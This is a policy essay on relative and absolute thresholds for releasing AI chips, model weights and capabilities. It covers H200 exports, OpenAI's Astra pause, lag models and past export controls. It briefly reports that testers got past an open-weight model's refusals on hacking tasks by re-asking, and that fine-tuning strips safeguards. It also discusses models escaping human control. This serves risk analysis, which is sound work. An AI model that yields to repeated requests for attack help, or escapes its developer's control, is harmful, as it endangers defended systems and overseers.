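# Relative and absolute capability thresholds for releasing AI chips, model weights and capabilities

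## Relative and absolute release thresholds

A release threshold is a rule for deciding when outsiders may have an AI chip, a trained AI model or one of a model's abilities. Two recent decisions rested on very different rules. In December 2025 US President Donald Trump said that the chip designer Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved customers in China. The H200 is a powerful chip for training and running AI models, but Nvidia already had a better one. *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’* (Boak, 2025) reported that the approval excluded the newer Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin line. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased model called Astra and concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of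 critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards existed. OpenAI's stated reason was what Astra might do, and its announcement did not mention any rival's model.

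The chip went ahead under a relative threshold, a rule that permits a release because something better exists. OpenAI held Astra back under an absolute threshold, which permits or forbids a release based on what the item can do, regardless of what else exists. An absolute threshold can be set at a level of capability, computing power or expected harm. Many developers of frontier models (the frontier being the most capable models or chips at a given date) have published policies with thresholds of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these thresholds set levels at which a company may pause deployment until its protections are sufficient. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released later. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability,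 released with much stronger protections.

A fixed ceiling restricts more products as technology improves, until somebody rewrites it, while a relative threshold moves with whatever it refers to. If the best model becomes far more dangerous, a model one step behind can become far more dangerous too and still pass. Rules often mix the two. The case for selling the H200 was relative, but the regulation that put it into effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets ceilings on processing performance and memory bandwidth that do not rise when Nvidia releases its next generation of chips.

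### What a supplier can take back

Access through a service is the easiest kind of release to reverse. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or contracts for, and users send it requests. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, this control lets the developer detect misuse, repair safeguards, cut off users and withdraw the model. The developer can also release some of a model's capabilities while restricting others. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop a task, sometimes a legitimate one, even after general release. However, a user who has already obtained working attack software keeps it after the account closes.

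Nothing comparable exists for model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says such models come with "no undo button" because copies circulate indefinitely. Copies do not reliably keep the developer's refusals and filters, since a modest amount of further training can remove them. When AISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse; the paper cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Further training can also make a model more capable than it was when its developer tested it.

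Chips fall somewhere in between, because a seller can stop future shipments but has little control over chips already delivered. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping H200-class chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in a single quarter. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large Chinese internet companies had by then obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. A government that regrets a chip sale can still block later batches, and the buyer can't copy the chips it already has, whereas model weights can be copied any number of times once downloaded.

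The harm from a mistaken threshold therefore depends heavily on what the supplier released. If a service's threshold turns out to be too lax, it does damage until the developer notices and tightens it. A threshold for weights has to be right on the day of release and stay right for every later modification and use.

### Behind what, and by how much

A relative threshold needs a reference point, and people who speak of releasing "older" or "weaker" technology have at least four in mind.

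One reference point for a relative threshold is the supplier's own best product. In July 2025, as Nvidia prepared to resume sales of a weaker chip called the H20 to China, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that America would not sell its best, second-best or third-best products there. *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) quotes him as settling on "fourth best". The supplier controls this reference point, because its previous best model becomes second best once it finishes a stronger one. If unreleased models count, outsiders cannot check the ranking.

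A relative threshold can also use a competitor's model as its baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) examined safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link levels of capability to required safeguards. At least six of the thirteen organisations with such a framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. For example, a company might relax its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. To do so soundly, it must assess the rival's model from outside, including safeguards that the rival may keep confidential.

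The best model already available for download is a firmer reference point, because anyone can test it and nobody can withdraw it. The last possible reference point is what the recipient country or company could build or buy without the release. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* relays a Bloomberg report that Trump saw less danger in the H200 because the Chinese company Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. According to the same report, administration aides hoped to preserve a lead of about 18 months for American buyers. These two reference points can support different conclusions about the same chip. If Huawei stalled while Nvidia kept advancing, a chip 18 months behind Nvidia's best could meet the aides' goal and still be well ahead of anything made in China.

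The distance also needs a unit. The H200 was one generation old, but a generation has no fixed size because the maker decides what counts as one. Quartz put the same distance at roughly 18 months. Rank, as in Lutnick's "fourth best", does not measure distance, since the top four products might be nearly identical. Index points come closer to measuring capability itself. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale. But a model with a middling overall score on any such index can still have one dangerous skill.

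*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares publicly available models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and trailed by 177 days. These figures leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that gap between GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, and the closed frontier. On Epoch's general index, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in late October, according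 to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

The choice of unit also affects which models pass. On 3 December, a rule requiring a model to trail by 100 days would have blocked Kimi and allowed Ergo, while a rule requiring it to trail by 30 index points would have allowed both. Kimi's lag, the time since a closed model first reached its level, was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, though the model had not changed. A developer can therefore meet a threshold measured in time by waiting, which is not a defect if the rule is meant to delay release. AISI values the lag because it gives defenders with access to the best closed systems time to act before the same capability becomes available without safeguards.

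### Marginal and absolute risk

Most relative thresholds are based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total. Suppose that a country's chance of a devastating cyberattack each year is 1% in a world without AI models, 4% with the models already available, and 4.5% if one more model is released. The absolute risk after the release is 4.5%. The marginal risk is 0.5 percentage points relative to the existing models and 3.5 points relative to the world without AI.

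Suppose existing models already put the risk at 4%, and a new model would add half a point. A developer whose rule allows up to one added point over existing models would release it. A regulator with a ceiling of 3% would refuse, although refusing would prevent only half a point of added risk, because earlier releases had already exceeded the ceiling. The best argument for the relative rule is that holding back one model achieves little when equivalent models are widely available. But if six developers release in turn, each adding half a point to the existing risk, every release passes the relative test and the country's risk rises to 7%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines this danger in what it calls post-AI baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available.

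Risk can accumulate even when each new model is no more dangerous than the last. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control and point out that a second such model could double the probability of an escape. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* models escapes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 2% for two models and 9.6% for ten. A rule that blocks only models more dangerous than their predecessors would allow the release of all ten.

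The result in these cases depends on whether the baseline moves. Some developers and researchers compare new models with the technology of 2023. This is a comparison in form, but it works much like an absolute threshold because the baseline is fixed, so all six half-points would show up against it.

No one can measure the absolute risk of catastrophe, which would otherwise be the natural thing to regulate. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and Williams and colleagues note that there is too little evidence to estimate their probability. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar obstacle in more ordinary uses of AI, where the correct answer needed to score a system may arrive late, be too expensive to obtain or never become known. It is often feasible to compare a new system with the one it would replace even when neither can be scored alone. Company policies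 avoid the problem by defining absolute thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level, in terms of capabilities instead of probabilities. Capabilities are easier to test than catastrophes, but testing them is still difficult. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

Relative thresholds appeal for commercial reasons as well as for convenience. Safeguards take time and money, and a company may reasonably question their benefit if a rival offers the same capability without them. Governments have commercial motives too. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the H200 decision as a search for middle ground. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which requires selling them some of it. David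 Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, opposed selling the best and latest chips but called the H20 "deprecated". According to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025), he also wanted American firms to take market share from Huawei. A relative threshold lets an official oppose selling the best chips while still supporting sales to China. It also updates automatically as technology advances. This fits the view of Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, that controls should evolve with technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

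Other industries use relative safety standards without obvious harm. GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That rule tightens as the state of the art gets safer, whereas a rule that refers to the least careful competitor can loosen. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

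A relative threshold permits the release of AI chips and models that trail a reference point by a set distance, but some releases are permanent, and the world may not be able to absorb them safely. That depends on how soon trailing chips and models become dangerous in their own right, and on what defenders do with the time they gain. An absolute threshold works only if developers and governments detect a dangerous capability before release, and if refusing to release it achieves something even when others go ahead. The evidence may well favour different rules for chips, model weights and services that their owners can switch off.

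## What a fixed lag behind the frontier can guarantee

Suppose a government lets developers publish a model's weights six months after the frontier passes that model's capability level. How long this rule keeps the public safe depends on how fast the frontier advances and how fast society learns to cope with new capabilities.

### A lag with one developer

Put capability and society's defences on a single scale of points. The frontier, counting unreleased models, starts at F₀ and rises by g points a month. A rule with a lag of L months permits whatever the frontier had reached L months ago, which after t months is F₀ + g(t − L). Society can at first withstand a model of level S₀ in anyone's hands, with no safeguards on it. That level rises by r points a month as organisations patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and so on. The rule is safe for as long as

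F₀ + g(t − L) ≤ S₀ + rt.

If g exceeds r, the left-hand side catches up sooner or later. Solving for t gives the month in which it does:

t* = (S₀ − F₀ + gL) / (g − r).

Suppose society starts 10 points ahead of the frontier, g is 2 and r is 1. A six-month lag then stays safe for (10 + 12) / 1 = 22 months. By that time the frontier has climbed 44 points and the public may have models 32 points above the original frontier, which is the most society can withstand. A twelve-month lag stays safe for 34 months. The six extra months of lag add twelve months of safety because defences keep improving in the meantime. In general, each month of lag adds g/(g − r) months, so the gain depends heavily on r. The table keeps g at 2 and the head start at 10 points, and gives the month in which the rule becomes unsafe.

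| Monthly improvement in defences (r) | No lag | Six-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 44 | 68 |
| 2 | never | never | never |

Unless defences improve as fast as the frontier does, a fixed lag delays a danger without limiting how large it becomes. If defences do keep pace, even a short lag can protect a society indefinitely. For example, a society that started 10 points behind the frontier would stay safe with a lag of five months.

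If defences improve more slowly than that, the lag has to grow by (g − r)/g months every month. In the worked example, it grows by half a month per month, so the public needs a six-month lag in month 22, twelve months in month 34 and two years in month 58. A regulator who kept to this schedule would in effect be applying an absolute threshold, expressed in months of lag, that is set at what society can withstand and raised as defences improve.

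*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same inequality to the gap between AI capability and human control, with two qualifications. First, capabilities can arrive faster than society responds without the gap widening, because the size of each change and the existing safety margin also matter. Second, the inequality assumes that both sides can be compared on a single fixed scale, which is a simplification. Defenders might keep pace in cybersecurity but lose ground in biology, in which case the same six-month lag would be ample for cybersecurity and too short for biology.

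### A second developer with a shorter lag

Suppose a second developer, perhaps in another country, is not bound by the rule and publishes at a lag of M months. The public can use whichever model is better, so only the smaller of L and M matters. If M is four months, society's margin runs out in month 18 whether the first developer waits six months, twelve or sixty, so lengthening L from six months to twelve no longer helps. The first developer's lag matters only if it is shorter than four months. A lag of two months, for example, brings the date forward to month 14.

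So the argument that a developer gains nothing by withholding what others already supply is partly right. But it applies only when L is longer than M, and it doesn't justify release by a developer who would be first.

M is unlikely to stay long forever, because any given level of AI performance gets cheaper to reach. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats a model's performance as a function of the money spent on computing power to train it. Cheaper chips and better algorithms raise that function over time, with two effects that the paper takes from work on training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance as its cost falls. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy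 on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities.

In Pilz and colleagues' account, the largest spender reaches a capability first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then, the largest spender is far ahead. In the lag model, the access effect keeps M finite and the performance effect keeps g above zero. A leader can therefore hold its lead for years without keeping any particular capability scarce. The lead does shrink where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, because the followers keep improving after the leader can't.

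M also differs between users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or imitate a closed model by training on its answers, while a small hospital's security staff cannot. Commey assumes that members of each group find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ. If a release would add capability q, it still adds q·e^(−λt) after t years, because some of the group would have found a substitute by then anyway. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, a release after one year adds 39% of its full value for the attackers, 50% for the defenders, and all of it for an opportunist with no other route.

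Those rates are assumptions, and a larger offensive payoff can reverse the comparison. Still, they show that the simple rule about L and M ignores who is being delayed. A lag can be useless against a foreign intelligence service but effective against a teenager, and it can also hold back the hospital. Earlier security research raised the same issue. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) reports a finding by Shapiro and Siegel that the effect of disclosure depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already.

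### Developers that peg to one another

So far M has been a fixed number. It stops being one when each developer's rule refers to what the others have published.

Suppose that five developers have strong models in reserve. Each publishes a model every three months and allows itself to go 2 points above the best rival model already public. Together they raise the best public model by 10 points a quarter, or about 3.3 a month, while the frontier rises by 2 points a month. If the best public model starts 12 points behind the frontier, a six-month lag, it catches up in nine months. Society's margin runs out in month 10, the same month as it would have with no lag.

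A stricter rule, under which developers may only match their rivals, is also vulnerable to this, because developers have to estimate how good a rival's model is. Even if they guess too high as often as too low, their errors push the baseline up. A developer that guesses too low publishes a weaker model and leaves the best public model where it was, while one that guesses too high publishes a stronger model, which everyone else may then match. If it published the weights, it cannot take them back. The errors are also unlikely to be evenly spread because, as Williams and colleagues note, public claims about a rival's model may exaggerate its performance, and competitive pressure can reinforce a company's biases.

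They also describe a fast version of the ratchet, in which one developer abandons a safety norm and the rest follow at once to avoid losing business. The ratchet may not even require one developer to abandon a norm first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if a company's baseline includes the systems it expects competitors to release, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the problem that total risk can climb undetected because organisations measure from different baselines.

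*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that using existing models as the baseline could produce exponential growth in risk, and rejects comparing each open-weight release with the last as a "slippery slope". Risk grows steadily if each release may add a fixed amount, as in the example of the five developers, but it compounds if the allowance is a percentage of existing risk. A rule that lets each release add 10% would allow risk to more than double in eight releases.

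### Jumps, shorter generations and later improvements

Frontier capability rises unevenly. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which tends to improve smoothly, from capabilities, which can appear abruptly once performance passes some point. AISI saw something similar in April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

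If the frontier leaps 12 points in month 6 of the worked example with a six-month lag, as much as it normally gains in half a year, the leap reaches the public in month 12. Permitted models are then 24 points above the original frontier, but society can withstand only 22, so the rule fails ten months early. A rule that required models to trail by 12 points instead of six months would do slightly worse. The two rules are identical while the frontier advances steadily, but after the leap the points rule immediately permits models 12 points better than before, and it fails in month 10. The six-month rule at least leaves six months between the leap and the release.

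A "one generation behind" rule is even weaker when progress speeds up. If a generation always adds 12 points and frontier progress doubles to 4 points a month, a generation lasts three months instead of six. The rule then becomes unsafe after a little over seven months, compared with eleven for a lag fixed at six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a related result with a more elaborate leader-and-follower model of agreements to restrain AI development. In that model, a lead gives time to respond because the follower must first close it, but growth in computing power shortens that time. In every variant that gave any time to respond, that time was shorter after 24 months than at the start.

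The lag model also assumes that a published model's capabilities stay fixed, but training techniques discovered later can improve copies downloaded years before. If such improvements add u points, they shorten the lag by u/g months. An extra 6 points would cut a six-month lag to three months and bring the date forward from month 22 to month 16. A rule could allow for this by requiring a longer lag at release, but setting its length would mean guessing the effect of techniques that nobody has invented yet.

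Finally, some harms depend very little on how capable the best available model is. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice and of chatbots that worsen a user's mental health, where harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose one user in a million comes to serious harm each year. A model with 10 million users harms ten people a year, and a rival's equally capable model that attracts 10 million new users harms ten more. The second release changes nothing in terms of L and M, because the public already had that capability. A relative threshold is therefore unsuited to harms like these. Even for deliberate misuse, releasing a model when an equivalent is already available leaves total risk unchanged only under conditions that Williams and colleagues think doubtful, such as attackers knowing that the equivalent exists.

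### What defenders do with the months

The lag model may be too pessimistic in assuming that defences improve at a rate r that doesn't depend on the frontier. Developers, and anyone they inform, can see what the frontier can do L months before the public gets it. If defenders need R months to prepare for each new capability they see, what society can withstand trails the frontier by R months and rises just as fast. Any lag of at least R months is then safe indefinitely, at any pace of progress. This is the most that a fixed lag can guarantee, and it is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time.

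In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner builds a strategy on this idea. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". Policy can target the frontier, which stays expensive and therefore easy to find, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year. The dangers from terrorists and criminals come mostly from fixed capabilities, so Toner expects attempts to contain them indefinitely to become more invasive and less effective over time, and would rather use the buffer to prepare.

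Defenders get more time to prepare if developers hold back open releases for longer, or if researchers forecast a dangerous capability before it arrives. With W months of advance warning, defenders have enough time if L + W is at least R. Three months of warning therefore give defenders as much time as three months of lag without delaying any products, although defenders cannot use the new model during the warning period.

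*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of preparation. Society can make a harmful use harder or more expensive to attempt, block the initial harm if someone does attempt it, or limit the damage afterwards. For an attack on the electricity supply, that might mean better detection of intruders, faster patching, and backup power for hospitals. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. In the lag model, this capacity determines r, or R.

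The weak point is the assumption that R stays constant. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood, and they warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. Some steps do not get faster when models improve. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which a defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Based on industry data, it assumes that installation takes about 63 days, whatever model the defender has. When both sides had the same model, replacing GPT-4o with the far stronger Mythos Preview barely changed the defender's losses but raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per round. Giving the defender Mythos Preview while the attacker still had the previous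 model cut the losses by more than a quarter and the frequency to 0.26.

The result supports a lag, provided that defenders can use the frontier model during it. Withholding the model from everyone gives defenders no lead over attackers. The exact figures are less reliable than the mechanism, because Landolt and colleagues could not observe how quickly each model finds or fixes a flaw and used estimates from a panel of AI-simulated experts instead.

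Commey works out the chance that a head start succeeds, meaning that defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and attackers find substitutes at rate λ, the chance with a window of L years is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)L)).

Commey's illustrative rates assume that defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. At those rates, a six-month window succeeds 60% of the time, a twelve-month window 70%, and no window more than 72%. If defenders instead need two years and attackers three months, a twelve-month window succeeds 11% of the time. A long lag can therefore contain almost no usable preparation time, so the evidence to ask for is how fast defenders actually deploy.

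In some fields, a better model may not help defenders enough, however quickly they act. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that finds attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and adds that defensive tools can also speed up offence. Toner responds that much of the preparation needs no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening DNA. Toner also concedes that the buffer may be too short if several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly improves models that are already public.

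An absolute threshold suits the dangers Toner has in mind, because they arise at fixed levels of capability. Bernardi and colleagues object that such a threshold would cover more and more small developers over time, perhaps eventually individual citizens, and that relative limits "may remain more feasible" if adaptation accompanies them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, where controls were enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. These objections apply to policing everyone who might train a dangerous model, but a handful of frontier developers can still apply an absolute threshold to their own releases. The public then gets the capability only when the next developer supplies it, M months after the frontier first reached it, and defenders have until then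 to prepare.

This reasoning does not cover AI systems that escape human control. Toner explicitly excludes that risk because societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. A lag on release also starts too late to address this risk, because a model could escape from its developer's own computers before it is released.

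## The record of relative thresholds in chip and computer export controls

The US government has controlled exports of powerful computers since the 1940s, so it has far more experience with thresholds for hardware than anyone has with thresholds for AI models. At various times it has restricted exports of a list of the fastest machines, set a fixed performance limit, and tried to keep China a certain number of generations behind. The fixed limits went out of date within a few years. The generation rule lasted longer, but the gap it was meant to preserve shrank while it was in force.

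### Limits on supercomputers

In 1984 the US and Japan, the two leading suppliers, agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that the two governments at first worked from a list of the ten or so most powerful machines. The list was a relative threshold set by rank, although officials also controlled any new computer that exceeded 100 million calculations per second. The governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to regard the licensing decisions as arbitrary.

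In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a published limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), calculated from a computer's hardware alone. Workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, soon reached the limit, and their makers became subject to rules written for supercomputer companies. When President Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee complained that the company's products now exceeded the limit. The administration proposed raising it to 2,000 Mtops that September and, after talks with Japan, settled on 1,500 in February 1994, nearly eight times the 1991 figure.

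In January 1996 the administration removed licence requirements for most exports up to 2,000 Mtops and sorted countries into four tiers. For countries such as China and Russia, it set a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. By February 2000 the president had revised the controls four times in seven years. They changed again in January 2002, according to *Export Controls*, an August 2002 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

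### The two-bound method

Goodman and colleagues wanted a method for choosing the limit that other analysts could repeat. They started from three premises behind the controls: that some important military problems need very powerful computers, that hostile countries have the expertise to work on those problems, and that governments can control who gets the computers. Controls serve no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and they cannot work if the third is false.

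These premises imply a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that hostile countries can obtain despite the controls. To estimate it, the study compared the best machines that countries such as Russia, China and India had with the best Western machines that were too small, numerous and widely sold to track, and used the performance of the more powerful.

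The upper bound comes from the computing power that dangerous projects need. The researchers asked people who worked on US military projects for the least powerful computer on which their work would still be useful. The answer often depended on how quickly the work had to be done. For example, a machine for breaking encryption keys may need to find each key within 24 hours, because the result loses much of its value after that. If the limit were above what such a project needs, a hostile country could buy a computer to carry it out.

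| Level in the 1995 study | Mtops |
|---|---|
| US limit in force | 1,500 |
| Lower bound, mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 |
| First cluster of military uses (research and development) | from about 7,000 |
| Second cluster (military operations, such as defence against anti-ship missiles) | from about 10,000 |
| Lower bound forecast for late 1996 or 1997 | about 7,500 |
| Lower bound forecast before 2000 | over 16,000 |

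In mid-1995, a limit between about 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops would have satisfied all three premises. The limit in force was far below that range, so officials were spending effort on computers that hostile countries could get anyway. Goodman and colleagues expected the range to close soon, with uncontrollable machines overtaking the needs of the first cluster within about two years and those of the second before the end of the decade. Better software could speed this up by reducing the computing power a project needed. They recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year, and complained that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure had built up.

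The lower bound is relative, since it depends on what else a buyer can get, while the upper bound is absolute. The method needs the lower bound to judge whether refusing a sale would have any effect, and the upper bound to judge whether refusing would prevent any harm. It also shows when a threshold has stopped working, which happens once the lower bound exceeds the needs of every dangerous project. No limit on exports can help then, and the government has to find another defence.

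The upper bound was the weaker half of the study. The researchers had about three months and could not review military uses comprehensively. They suspected most of these uses were already possible on machines whose export could not be controlled, or would be by 2000. They also doubted that Mtops was the right measure, because some military systems depended less on raw processing power than on communication between computers. They foresaw that the industry might move from building single powerful machines to linking many ordinary ones, which a limit on each machine would not stop.

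Even so, much of Clinton's October 1995 overhaul of the controls rested on the study, according to Georgia Tech's entry for *Building on the Basics*. GAO noted in 1998 that the study had warned of increasingly ineffective controls on less powerful machines and an unreasonable burden on the computer industry. That argument relies only on the lower bound. Governments find it easier to act on evidence that a control has become futile, because companies that lose sales will supply plenty of it, while no comparable lobby measures how much computing power a missile designer needs.

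### Two generations behind

For chipmaking equipment, US officials used a relative rule with no published number. The agencies' stated practice was to keep China two generations behind the best commercial production. GAO examined the rule in an April 2002 report, also titled *Export Controls*. It found that the regulations did not specify how far behind the leading technology an export had to be, and that the Commerce and Defense departments had not recently assessed the national security and economic effects. The government approved most exports of chipmaking equipment and materials to China.

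Meanwhile, the gap narrowed. GAO estimated that Chinese manufacturing was seven to ten years behind American manufacturing in 1986 and two years behind or less by 2002, so China gained roughly four to six months on the US each year. China did this largely by acquiring technology from abroad, and GAO noted that the improved factories could support more capable weapons as well as consumer electronics. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate such controls, had not affected China's ability to buy the equipment. As with the second developer in the lag model, a two-generation rule in one country cannot guarantee a two-generation gap if suppliers elsewhere sell newer technology.

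In a 2008 follow-up, GAO found that China had remained one generation behind since 2002, judging by the size of the features on its chips. A defender of the old practice could point out that China never caught up, but the gap was half what the agencies had said they wanted. Even a stable gap of one generation let Chinese chips improve whenever the leaders' chips did.

In a September 2022 speech, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected what he called the earlier "sliding scale" approach, under which the US needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said the US now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

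That goal is still relative, because a lead is a distance between two countries, but it calls for a different kind of rule. If the US freezes the performance it will export while its own chips keep improving, the gap between them widens without any new decision. The controls it introduced the following month set fixed performance limits. Sullivan's formula lacks an upper bound in the 1995 sense, because "as large as possible" doesn't specify which uses are dangerous or how large a lead would be enough.

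Taiwan uses the older approach mainly to keep the leading chip plants, and the leverage they bring, at home. Its "N-2" rule, as officials there called it in late 2025, requires Taiwanese chipmakers' overseas plants to use technology two generations behind the best in Taiwan. A generation gap suits this goal better than it suits arms control, because an advanced plant in Arizona threatens Taiwan's position in the industry more than its safety.

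### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit within the US limits on processing power. In July 2025 Lutnick defended its sale by calling it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, which sounded like a policy based on rank, but within five months Trump had approved the H200. A rule of "one generation behind" would treat the two chips alike, since both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind Blackwell, even though the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

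The January 2026 regulation sets fixed performance limits and does not mention generations. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832, which is under the TPP limit. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, which is well over it.

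These limits are absolute, but the government based them on existing products. Trump had already announced which chips would be allowed, and a legal briefing on JD Supra describes the limits as covering chips no better than the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The bureau justified the change by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority", which is a relative goal. An upper bound like the one in the 1995 study would instead be based on the computing power required for something China might do with the chips, such as training a model able to attack well-defended networks.

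The argument for selling the H200 will shape the next decision, because it will apply equally well to Blackwell chips once Nvidia has replaced them. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicts that chipmakers will use the opening to seek exports of more advanced chips. It also notes that the rule states current policy, which the administration can change at any time. The supercomputer limits were also fixed numbers, and officials raised them repeatedly.

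### The case for selling

The government justified H200 sales partly on commercial grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the new policy quoted Kessler as saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips.

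The testing requirement also supported the government's plan to take a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the bureau would still refuse applications by default to ship them to China from abroad. The chips therefore had to pass through the US, where the government could charge a 25% import tariff. CNAS suggests this route may have been a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

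Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a broader argument. In a podcast interview in April 2026, he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In December he told the Senate Banking Committee that the US is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

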